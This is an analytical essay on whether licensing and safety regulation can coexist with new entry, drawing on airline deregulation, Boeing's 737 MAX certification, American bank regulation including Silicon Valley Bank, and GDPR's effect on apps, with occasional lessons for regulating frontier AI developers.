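Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could enter the industry, where they could fly and what they could charge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately decided whether their planes, crews and maintenance were safe. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 ended the economic controls but kept the safety ones. Airlines are therefore a good test of whether an industry can let in new firms without becoming more dangerous if every firm must meet the same safety standard. The FAA also regulates the makers of large airliners, but hardly any new manufacturers have entered that industry.

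### Who entered and who survived

In forty years, the board admitted no new airlines to the group that flew the main long-distance routes. After 1978, a new airline no longer had to prove that the public needed another one, but it still had to show that it had enough money and competent managers, and it had to earn an operating certificate from the FAA.

Kelly and Amburgey counted 178 foundings and 86 failures among certificated airlines between 1926 and 1985. Both rose sharply after 1978, but the failure rate did not. More airlines failed each year because there were more of them. Large airlines were less likely to fail than small ones. Young airlines were no more likely to fail than old ones, contrary to what organizational ecologists expect, though the records of the earliest airlines are incomplete.

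Those figures end before most of the airline closures and mergers. Pan Am and Eastern closed in 1991, and American bought TWA in 2001. Between 2008 and 2013, Delta merged with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran, and American with US Airways. These four groups now carry more than two-thirds of domestic passenger traffic. If each had a 17 per cent share, together they would add only about 0.12 to the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. But passengers can choose only among the airlines that fly their route, and there may be only one or two.

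Kelly and Amburgey noted that a "big four" had always dominated the industry, so deregulation changed which airlines were large more than it changed how many were. Southwest, which flew only within Texas before 1978, is now one of the four. New airlines still enter the market, as Avelo and Breeze did in 2021, but small ones struggle. A judge blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines in January 2024, and Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025.

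### Did changing strategy endanger airlines?

Kelly and Amburgey studied 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985 to test inertia theory's prediction that changing a core feature, in this case strategy, makes an organization more likely to fail. They recorded when an airline moved between carrying one product, such as passengers, and carrying several, such as passengers, mail and freight. They also recorded when it bought into other businesses or sold them.

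None of these changes had a significant effect on an airline's risk of failure. Most airlines did not respond to deregulation with major changes of this kind, and airlines became less likely to buy or sell other businesses. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that they moved money back into flying because of new opportunities there. Older airlines were less likely than young ones to make two of the four kinds of change.

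The study therefore supports the claim that organizations resist change but not the claim that change endangers them. That weakens the theory's account of selection. If firms can change their core features safely, selection is unlikely to favour rigid firms, and a regulator can demand deep changes from firms without destroying them.

However, each kind of change occurred only 10 to 34 times, so the study could have missed a moderate danger. It also left out important changes, such as the move to hub airports, and did not measure goals or forms of authority, which are closer to safety culture than a decision to carry freight is.

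Kelly and Amburgey also found that airlines tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before. But *Dynamics of Organizational Inertia, Routines, and Adaptation* cites later work by Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2008), who found that organizations became less likely to change as their changes accumulated. Firms with many past changes may simply have always been more inclined to change.

### Airline safety after deregulation

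Critics expected price competition to make airlines cut corners. The lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, whom McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes, argued in 1990 that it already had. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link between money and safety on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. Nine of them had entered scheduled interstate service after 1978. The model was:

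expected accidents = departures × exp(b × operating margin + effects of other conditions)

The operating margin is the previous year's profit, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. The estimate of b was −0.97, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. It implies that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher has an expected accident rate about 7 per cent lower, for example 3.17 rather than 3.42 accidents per million departures. The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, so it does not arise just because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

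The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Rose suggested that large airlines might have less trouble raising money, or that the FAA might watch them more closely. If so, inspectors could do more good by concentrating on smaller airlines in financial trouble.

Accident risk did not rise after deregulation. In one version of Rose's model, it fell by about 7 per cent a year from 1957 to 1986, a total fall of nearly nine-tenths. Much of the decline came from better aircraft and air traffic control, so it does not show that deregulation was harmless, since risk might have fallen faster without deregulation.

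Studies of the new airlines disagreed. In 1989, Kanafani and Keeler found no sign that newcomers were less safe than established airlines, while Barnett and Higgins found that passengers on the new jet airlines faced a higher risk of death. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can determine the result of such a comparison.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers who are just short of a financial target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety. On this evidence, regulators should also watch airlines that are not close to bankruptcy.

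The long improvement in safety continued, and accidents on American passenger airlines killed only two passengers between February 2009 and January 2025. Then an airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. Customers probably had little to do with the improvement, because they cannot easily tell which airline is safer and so cannot reward it with their business. Savage argues that airlines would offer different levels of safety if the market worked well, but that market failures leave little difference among mainstream airlines.

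### ValuJet

ValuJet began flying in 1993 with two old jets and had about fifty by early 1996. It kept fares low partly by hiring contractors to do its maintenance. In February 1996, FAA staff drafted a memo suggesting that the agency consider making ValuJet qualify for its certificate again, but the airline kept flying. On 11 May, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had sent oxygen generators as cargo without making them safe.

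Accident investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet's failure to supervise it, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Certification had let ValuJet enter the industry as a small airline, but the FAA did not keep up as it grew. Even this notorious safety failure did not remove the company from the industry. ValuJet stopped flying in June, returned in September, and took the name AirTran the following year after a merger. Southwest later bought it. Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation so that the agency could concentrate on safety.

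### Why two companies make most large airliners

A large airliner needs three kinds of approval. The maker first earns a type certificate by showing that the design meets detailed standards. For example, the wings must be able to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone must be able to leave the plane within 90 seconds using half the exits. A production certificate then confirms that the factory can build the design reliably. Finally, each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate.

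Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners. Certification is expensive, but it is probably not the main reason they have so few competitors. Suppose a new airliner costs $15 billion to develop, and would cost $13 billion without certification. If each plane earns $10 million more than it costs to build, the maker must sell 1,500 planes to break even with certification and 1,300 without it. Few newcomers could sell even 1,300. How much certification actually adds to the cost is hard to measure, because a careful maker would run many of the same tests anyway.

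Development and production costs also seem to explain why some manufacturers left the market. Lockheed, which stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas, which merged with Boeing in 1997, both had approved aircraft and long experience with the FAA. In Canada, Bombardier won approval for a new airliner in 2015 but could not sell enough, and in 2018 it handed control of the programme to Airbus for a token price.

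Certification is a bigger obstacle for Comac, a Chinese state-owned company. Its C919 entered service in China in 2023, but in 2025 the head of Europe's aviation regulator expected European approval to take another three to six years.

Certification also favours established makers because they can update an approved design and have the regulator concentrate on what has changed, while a newcomer has no approved design to update. Boeing first won approval for the 737 in 1967 and has been updating it ever since.

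### Checks by the maker's own staff

The FAA delegates most of the checks. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule let whole organizations take on the work. Boeing has more than 1,000 staff who approve designs, witness tests and inspect planes on the agency's behalf, according to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024). Boeing pays these staff, but they must act independently of the company while doing this work.

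Delegation gives the regulator expertise that it could not easily hire. A regulator of frontier AI developers might also need to delegate, since many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. But delegation works only if employees can reject their employer's product without harming their careers.

### The 737 MAX

In 2011, Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor.

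Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. During testing in 2016, Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight-control software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA group that set training requirements did not learn of this. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

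In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made the software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX until the plane crashed off Indonesia. The FAA calculated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX planes might crash over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (Fox Business, *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds*). The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

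Delegation was part of the problem, because the FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing. But if the FAA had done every check itself, it would still have needed Boeing to tell it how the software had changed. Treating the plane as an update also gave Boeing a reason to make the changes look small.

### What keeps a safety culture alive

Aviation has institutions that encourage people to report danger. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power to punish anyone, so staff have less reason to fear it. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly.

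The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticize the FAA as well as the companies. Its conclusions about the cause of an accident cannot serve as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This matters in a liability regime, where people may hide a mistake that could cost their employer millions.

Airlines also pool safety reports and data from flight recorders. An airline can then learn from its rivals' near misses that an approach to an airport is dangerous before it has a crash there itself. Safety therefore depends less on selection, because firms can learn from a failure without any of them going out of business.

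These institutions work only if people trust them. The expert panel used the psychologist James Reason's account of safety culture, which has five parts:

- Reporting: people report hazards and their own mistakes.
- Just: the organization punishes recklessness but not honest error.
- Flexible: in an emergency, decisions pass to those who know most.
- Learning: the organization changes when reports show that it should.
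- Informed: managers and staff know where the dangers are.

### What the panel found at Boeing

Congress ordered the review after the MAX crashes. The panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys. It found a "disconnect" on safety between senior managers and the rest of the company. On paper, Boeing had adopted all five parts of Reason's model, but many employees could not explain them.

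Boeing set up a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their managers, who did not always record them. A manager who decided an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's report. Boeing reorganized its delegated staff to protect them from pressure, but it could still retaliate against them through their salaries or by furloughing them.

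The panel also found that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's delegated staff, without consulting either.

Product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of Boeing executives' annual bonuses in 2022. The company tracked how many employees finished their safety training, but not whether they had learned from it.

The panel gives one clear example of decline. When Boeing designed the 757 and 767, its specialists in how pilots interact with aircraft set the industry standard. Their influence faded after Boeing reorganized, cut staff and moved its headquarters. The panel's other evidence of decline is weaker, because it relied mainly on interviews and did not compare Boeing with Airbus or with its own past. The panel also did not investigate how the FAA certified the MAX.

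Boeing's response to the crashes fits the idea that procedures change more easily than culture. Within three years it had set up a board safety committee and a reporting system and appointed a chief safety officer. Five years after the second crash, employees still feared retaliation and doubted that the new programme would last.

### Changes since 2024

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a piece of the fuselage blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the piece in place. A six-week FAA audit then found that Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had repeatedly broken quality-control requirements, according to the Oman Observer. The FAA limited 737 production. That October, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying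 and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing such problems were not effective.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 planes after the crashes and a series of manufacturing defects. In 2025, it let Boeing issue them every other week and issued the rest itself. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), the agency and Boeing found similar production quality over eight months, and Boeing regained full authority in July 2026.

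Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the planes came from the same factories in the same months. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA would compare their results with its own, and they may become less careful now that the comparison has ended. The test also concerned finished planes, whereas the MAX crashes came from a design flaw.

Problems have continued. In November 2026, the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, raising concern that lightning could ignite fuel tanks (Ryan, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, 2026). The same month, the Transportation Department's inspector general began auditing how well the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*). The FAA may lack the staff to watch Boeing closely. A senior auditor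 told Congress that shortages made it difficult to complete all required inspections (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026).

### A safe industry with a protected manufacturer

Aviation's record is strong evidence that certification can keep an industry safe while firms enter and leave it. Hundreds of airlines have entered, merged or failed since deregulation in 1978, and flying has become far safer. Accident risk was already falling at a similar rate before deregulation, so most of the improvement probably came from better technology and from airlines adapting, and less of it from selection among airlines.

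Boeing's history supports a less favourable reading. Certification did not prevent the company's culture from weakening, and the high cost of entry kept new companies from replacing it. Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing could turn only to Airbus, which has an order backlog of about ten years. Governments also had strong reasons to keep Boeing in business, as they do with banks they consider too important to fail.

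Boeing's failures shrank its business for a time but did not drive it out of the market. It lost money every year from 2019 to 2024. Its share of the planes delivered by Boeing and Airbus fell from half in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2024, then recovered to 43 per cent in 2025.

Certification explains only part of this protection, because development costs would probably have kept the number of makers very small anyway. Looser certification would therefore have done little to bring in a safer rival, and it would have removed the FAA's power to ground the MAX and limit production. But with so few makers, the FAA could not rely on competition to replace a careless one. It had to detect the decline itself, which was hard while it depended on Boeing's staff for many of its checks.

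## Banks: charters, owners' liability and size thresholds

Much of the harm from a bank's failure falls on people outside the bank. Depositors can lose their savings, and panic can spread to sound banks. For more than two centuries, American governments have tried to make banks careful by controlling who may open one. For much of that time, they also made owners pay extra when a bank failed, and since 2010 they have set stricter rules for banks above certain sizes.

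### Owners who could lose their stake twice

From 1817 until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their investment, and the banking supervisor could also demand up to the face value of their shares to repay depositors and other creditors. Someone holding shares with a face value of $100 might owe another $100.

Suppose a bank's owners have invested $10 million, equal to the face value of their shares. They are considering a loan that is equally likely to gain $18 million or lose $30 million, so on average it loses $6 million. With ordinary limited liability, the owners can lose only their $10 million, so the loan is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 10 = $4 million to them on average. With double liability, they can lose $20 million, so the loan costs them $1 million on average.

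Double liability resembles the bonds that Texas required of oil companies, except that the extra money comes from the owners, and only after the bank has failed. The money therefore cannot help the bank absorb a loss, so if banks with double liability fail less often, it is probably because they behave differently.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. It compared banks in six limited-liability states, such as New Jersey and Missouri, with banks of similar size in neighbouring double-liability states. Each pair of states was in the same Federal Reserve district, and nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, failed at similar rates in both states.

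Banks with limited liability got into trouble 29 per cent more often. They were 20 per cent more likely to close permanently and 69 per cent more likely to be taken over, which was often how a failing bank disappeared. The result held when Aldunate and colleagues used the national banks to control for local shocks. Neither other state banking rules nor banks' choice between state and national regulation explained it.

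In 1928 the limited-liability banks did not borrow more or hold less cash than the other group, so a supervisor who looked only at balance sheets before the crash would have missed the difference between them. The limited-liability banks may have made riskier loans, or gambled after their first losses in the hope of recovering. Their depositors may also have withdrawn their money sooner.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. States with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930. A county-level study of 1929 to 1933 found no significant relationship. These studies used averages for whole states or counties. Aldunate and colleagues followed individual banks and matched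 them more closely, so their result deserves more weight.

Double liability could also fail if depositors feel safe and stop watching the bank, or if shares pass to people too poor to pay the extra amount. Historical studies have found little sign of the second problem.

### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies the liability of bank managers rather than of all shareholders. A husband traditionally gained control of much of his wife's property when they married, and his creditors could claim it. In the nineteenth century, New England states passed laws that protected wives' property in new marriages. A banker who married before the law risked the couple's combined wealth if his bank failed, while one who married afterwards risked mainly his own.

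Koudijs and colleagues used this difference to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law passed borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Comparing bankers by wedding date is useful because few people would time a wedding around a future banking crisis. Age could explain some of the difference, since bankers who married later were probably younger and younger managers might take more risks. But age alone would not explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

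Before the Depression, bank managers and directors usually owned large stakes in their banks, so double liability fell on the people who made the decisions. In the early 1930s, supervisors also demanded payment from many shareholders who had no part in running the failed banks and were already in financial trouble. Resentment over these demands, along with new federal deposit insurance and closer supervision, led governments to repeal double liability soon after 1933.

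Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, argue that economic theory can explain both why double liability lasted so long and why it ended. In their view, it worked less well once bank ownership was spread among many people. The legal scholars Macey and Miller instead called the repeal a political mistake, and the Depression results give them some support. Both views may be partly right. Double liability for a frontier AI developer with publicly traded shares would fall largely on investors who have no say in what the company releases. The New England evidence suggests that making its managers liable would be more effective.

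### A licence worth protecting

Deposit insurance protects savers, but it also lets a risky bank borrow from them as cheaply as a safe one. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that this caused little trouble for almost fifty years because banks had valuable charters to lose if they failed, and that it caused much more in the 1980s because those charters had become less valuable.

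A charter is a bank's licence to operate. If the government limits the number of charters, each bank can pay depositors less or charge borrowers more than it could in a competitive market. The charter's value is the present value of these extra profits, and it disappears if the bank fails. Economists estimate it by comparing the bank's stock market value with the money its shareholders have put in.

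In the example of the risky loan, suppose the owners have limited liability but also hold a charter worth V million dollars. The loan is then worth

0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × (10 + V) = 4 − V/2

A charter worth more than $8 million makes the loan unattractive. If competition reduces the charter's value to $2 million, the loan is worth $3 million to the owners, and a previously cautious bank becomes reckless under the same managers.

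In a 1988 working paper, Keeley tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Charter values fell sharply in the 1970s as competition grew, and banks with less valuable charters took more risk and held less capital. On this account, a licensing regime makes firms safer partly by keeping rivals out. Opening the market could make the industry more dangerous even if the newcomers were careful, because established firms would respond by taking more risk.

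Charter values later recovered. Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, found that more than half of publicly traded bank companies had negative estimated charter values by mid-1990, when many banks were failing. By the end of 2003, almost all had positive ones. Between 1990 and 1993, nearly all the improvement came from banks that survived or had recently opened, and very little came from the closure of weak banks.

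Competition can also improve banks through selection. Furlong and Kwan cite Jayaratne and Strahan, who found that costs and loan losses fell after states let banks open branches more freely, apparently because efficient banks took business from inefficient ones. Keeley had found that the same kind of reform tended to lower charter values. A single reform can therefore both give banks less reason to be careful and shift business towards those that lend better. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová analysed 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that conclusions about competition's overall effect depend systematically on how researchers define competition and stability.

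### Banks too important to fail

Keeley's argument assumes that a failing bank loses its charter. If the government rescued the bank and left the owners in control, they would keep V, and the risky loan would again be worth $4 million. Real rescues often leave the shareholders with nothing. But if the bank's lenders expect the government to repay them, they will lend at low interest rates no matter how risky the bank becomes.

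In 1984, regulators protected even the uninsured creditors of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The official in charge of national banks then indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990) found that share prices rose at banks thought to be covered and fell at other banks. The guarantee therefore gave large banks an advantage unrelated to how well they were run.

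Better evidence on risk comes from Germany, which agreed in 2001 to end government guarantees for its public savings banks. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that the savings banks responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers, while German banks that had never had the guarantee did not.

Guarantees may also explain why Keeley's pattern has not lasted. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, studied American bank companies from 1995 to 2023 and found the opposite pattern, in which more valuable franchises predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. Both market power and government guarantees raised a bank's value. A high value can therefore mean that a bank has a lot to lose, or that investors expect taxpayers to bear part of any loss. Similarly, if a government's armed forces or public services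 came to depend on an AI developer, the developer's size would make it cautious only if its owners believed that the government would let it fail.

### Why so few new banks opened after 2010

Americans founded an average of more than 130 banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, asked how much of this fall was due to the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The shortage of new banks was the main reason that the number of American banks fell and their typical size grew.

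Low interest rates were the main alternative explanation. A new bank has no older loans at higher rates and keeps much of its money in short-term deposits with other banks, so its margins depend heavily on current rates. Adams and Gramlich modelled whether a bank would open in each county in each year, using interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They added a variable for everything else that changed from 2010. The model's predictions separate the two influences:

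| Economic conditions | Other changes from 2010 | Predicted new banks a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | No | 136 |
| As in 2013 | No | 34 |
| As in 2006 | Yes | 9 |

The weak economy and low interest rates alone would have cut the number of new banks by 75 per cent, and the other changes alone by 94 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because either influence could have deterred the same founder. The other changes include regulation, the fear left by the crisis and any unusual effect of interest rates close to zero, so Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93 per cent of the decline.

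They also noted that existing banks were expanding into new areas far less often than before, which rules aimed only at new banks cannot explain. Banks' running costs, which should include the cost of compliance, had not visibly risen. But these cost figures come only from banks that opened, so they cannot show whether compliance costs stopped others from opening.

Later events suggest that low interest rates were not the main obstacle to opening new banks. Rates rose above 5 per cent in 2023, yet only six banks opened in 2024 and four in 2025, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* (2026). Openings since the crisis peaked at 15 in 2022, according to American Banker's *Florida de novo group set to exit the starting blocks*. This evidence is imperfect because the sudden rise in rates also caused several bank failures in 2023, which may have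 frightened investors.

Founders often complain about how much capital they must raise before opening a bank. Industry advisers interviewed by Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) for S&P Global said that $10 million could be enough before the crisis, but that regulators have since usually required at least $20 million. The founders of BankMiami raised most of their money quickly but then spent months short of a $32.5 million target. A high capital requirement makes a new bank safer because its owners have more to lose, but it also selects for founders with rich backers.

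Applications for national bank charters have begun to recover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which grants them, received 138 in 1998 and none in 2012, 2014 or 2015. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists 18 applications and 7 approvals in 2025, and 22 applications and 14 approvals in 2026 up to 5 August. These figures include trust banks, which look after assets and often take no ordinary deposits. Some approved banks never open. Seay and Mangulabnan counted three openings of traditional community banks in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026.

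Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in an August 2026 statement that regulators had discouraged applicants for more than a decade, and he credited the recovery to reforms that made the process clearer and faster (OCC 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the recovery did begin without the economy returning to its 2006 state. If he is right, officials' attitudes can keep firms out of a market that the law allows them to enter.

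The new applicants also differ from the old ones. Many are financial technology and cryptocurrency firms that see a rare chance to get a charter while regulators are friendly, according to American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026). BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum* (2026) reports that Ford, GM and Stellantis have provisional approval for deposit insurance. It also reports that Erebor Bank, which serves technology companies, had $1.7 billion in assets less than two months after its founding in February 2026. Banks founded between 1994 and 2013 averaged $33 million in assets in their first year.

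### Staying below the line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to larger banks. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets came under the new consumer protection bureau, had to run their own stress tests and earned less from debit cards because the law capped the fees. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced tougher rules on capital, liquidity and planning for their own failure.

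A threshold imposes its cost all at once. Suppose a bank earns 1 per cent on its assets, and crossing $10 billion will cost it $10 million a year. Just below the threshold, it earns about $100 million. It must grow to $11 billion before it earns that much again, so it has reason either to stay below the threshold or to jump well past it, for example by merging.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that banks bunched just below Dodd-Frank's size thresholds. It used this bunching to estimate the cost of the rules, since a bank will give up profitable growth only if crossing a threshold would cost more than the growth would earn. The estimated cost was substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. Bunching also means that a threshold changes firms' sizes without necessarily changing how safe they are.

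In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had lobbied for a higher threshold in 2015, as its assets approached $50 billion. In 2019, the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

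### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Higher rates also make deposits more valuable to a bank that can pay depositors less than the market rate, and this gain can offset losses on bonds. But this protection is limited if depositors run (San Francisco Fed, 2024). About 94 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured.

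On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, then the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. A review by GAO, Congress's audit office, also found that regulators had seen problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

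Barr's review also argued that the looser rules, and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive, had made the failure more likely. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed to hold more cash and assets that it could easily sell, and the review estimated that it would have been 9 per cent short of the requirement in December 2022. It would also have had to deduct some of its bond losses from its reported capital. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the changes in 2019, rejected this part of the review.

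The critics' point about stress tests is reasonable. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time assumed interest rates would fall in a crisis, so an earlier test might have missed the danger. The liquidity shortfall is harder to dismiss, because a required figure would have shown it before the run. But supervisors had already failed to enforce many warnings, and they might not have enforced another.

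The bank's growth made both problems worse. The Federal Reserve adjusted too slowly as a small firm became a large one, as the FAA had with ValuJet. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue in AI law could have the same weakness if a developer grows faster than its regulator can respond.

The size threshold also failed to identify which banks the government would protect. Silicon Valley Bank had less than $250 billion in assets, yet two days after closing it, the authorities guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. In May, JPMorgan Chase, already the largest American bank, bought the failing First Republic. The crisis removed badly managed banks, but it also left more of the industry with a bank that the government was even less likely to let fail.

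### Measuring a bank's culture

Official reviews usually judge a firm's culture after something has gone wrong. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, tried to measure it with an experiment on 128 employees of a large international bank. Each person tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing in advance which result would win about $20 on each toss. Each could therefore cheat without being individually caught.

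Before the tosses, half of the employees answered questions about their work at the bank, and the others answered questions about everyday life. Those asked about everyday life reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reports, while those asked about their work reported winning 58.2 per cent. If people misreport a share c of their losing tosses, the expected share of reported wins is 0.5 + 0.5c, so 58.2 per cent implies that the employees asked about their work misreported roughly 16 per cent of their losses.

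Cohn and colleagues attributed the difference to the norms that employees associated with their work. A tendency for banking to attract dishonest people cannot explain it, because the employees were randomly assigned their questions. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs did not have the same effect.

*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with more than 700 bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their work did not make them significantly more dishonest. The original result may have been due to chance, or to the culture of one bank or one country.

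Cohn and colleagues replied that banks decide whether to let researchers in, and those with the most to hide may refuse. This objection applies to any voluntary measure of safety culture. A regulator that wants to compare firms would need the power to test all of them, as Congress gave investigators access to Boeing. Even then, a coin-toss experiment would reveal more about whether employees are honest with a researcher than about whether they report danger to their managers.

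## Apps and websites under Europe's privacy law

In the mid-2010s almost anyone could publish a phone app, whereas a founder needs a charter to open a bank. Developers were adding about 200,000 apps a quarter to Google's Play Store, the main shop for Android phones, when the European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. The law took effect on 25 May 2018 and placed new duties on an industry that was cheap to enter and had faced little regulation. Economists have studied how it affected apps, the companies that supply technology to websites, and investment in start-ups.

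### What the law requires

The GDPR applies to any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. Personal data include the cookie identifiers that websites use to recognize a browser. A firm must collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and report breaches. It must also let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data. Regulators expect websites and their advertising partners to get consent, which counts only if people opt in after learning what the data are for and which companies will receive them.

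The GDPR lets a firm launch a product without the prior approval that a licensing regime would require. Unlike ordinary liability, it also lets regulators fine a firm for neglecting a duty without showing that anyone was harmed. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is larger, so it is €20 million for any firm with revenue below €500 million. A fine of that size would bankrupt most small developers, which makes them judgment-proof against it, as small Texas oil companies were against the cost of a serious accident.

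### A third of the apps disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million Play Store apps every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, from 2.8 million. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

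They also surveyed 650 German developers who were still in business in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Thirty-eight per cent of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen.

The law is likely to affect existing and new apps differently. The developer of an existing app knows what the app earns and will withdraw it if that doesn't cover the cost of compliance, so most of the withdrawn apps will probably have few users. The developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. If those guesses are poor, higher costs will keep developers from releasing some apps that would have succeeded, along with others that would have failed.

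Suppose developers used to release 1,000 new apps a quarter, and 50 of them reached 100,000 installations. If the law removed 47 per cent of new apps at random, about 26 of the 50 would remain, whereas all 50 would remain if it removed only failures. The number of apps this successful actually fell by 40 per cent, which would leave 30. That is close to the random result, so developers seem to have had little idea which apps would succeed.

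Janßen and colleagues then estimated users' long-run loss, once every available app had been released during the period of lower entry. If the missing apps were a random selection, users would lose 32 per cent of the value they get from apps. If developers had slight foresight about which apps would succeed, as the figures for successful apps imply, the loss would be 17.5 per cent. It would also be smaller if the remaining apps were closer substitutes for the missing ones than the researchers assumed.

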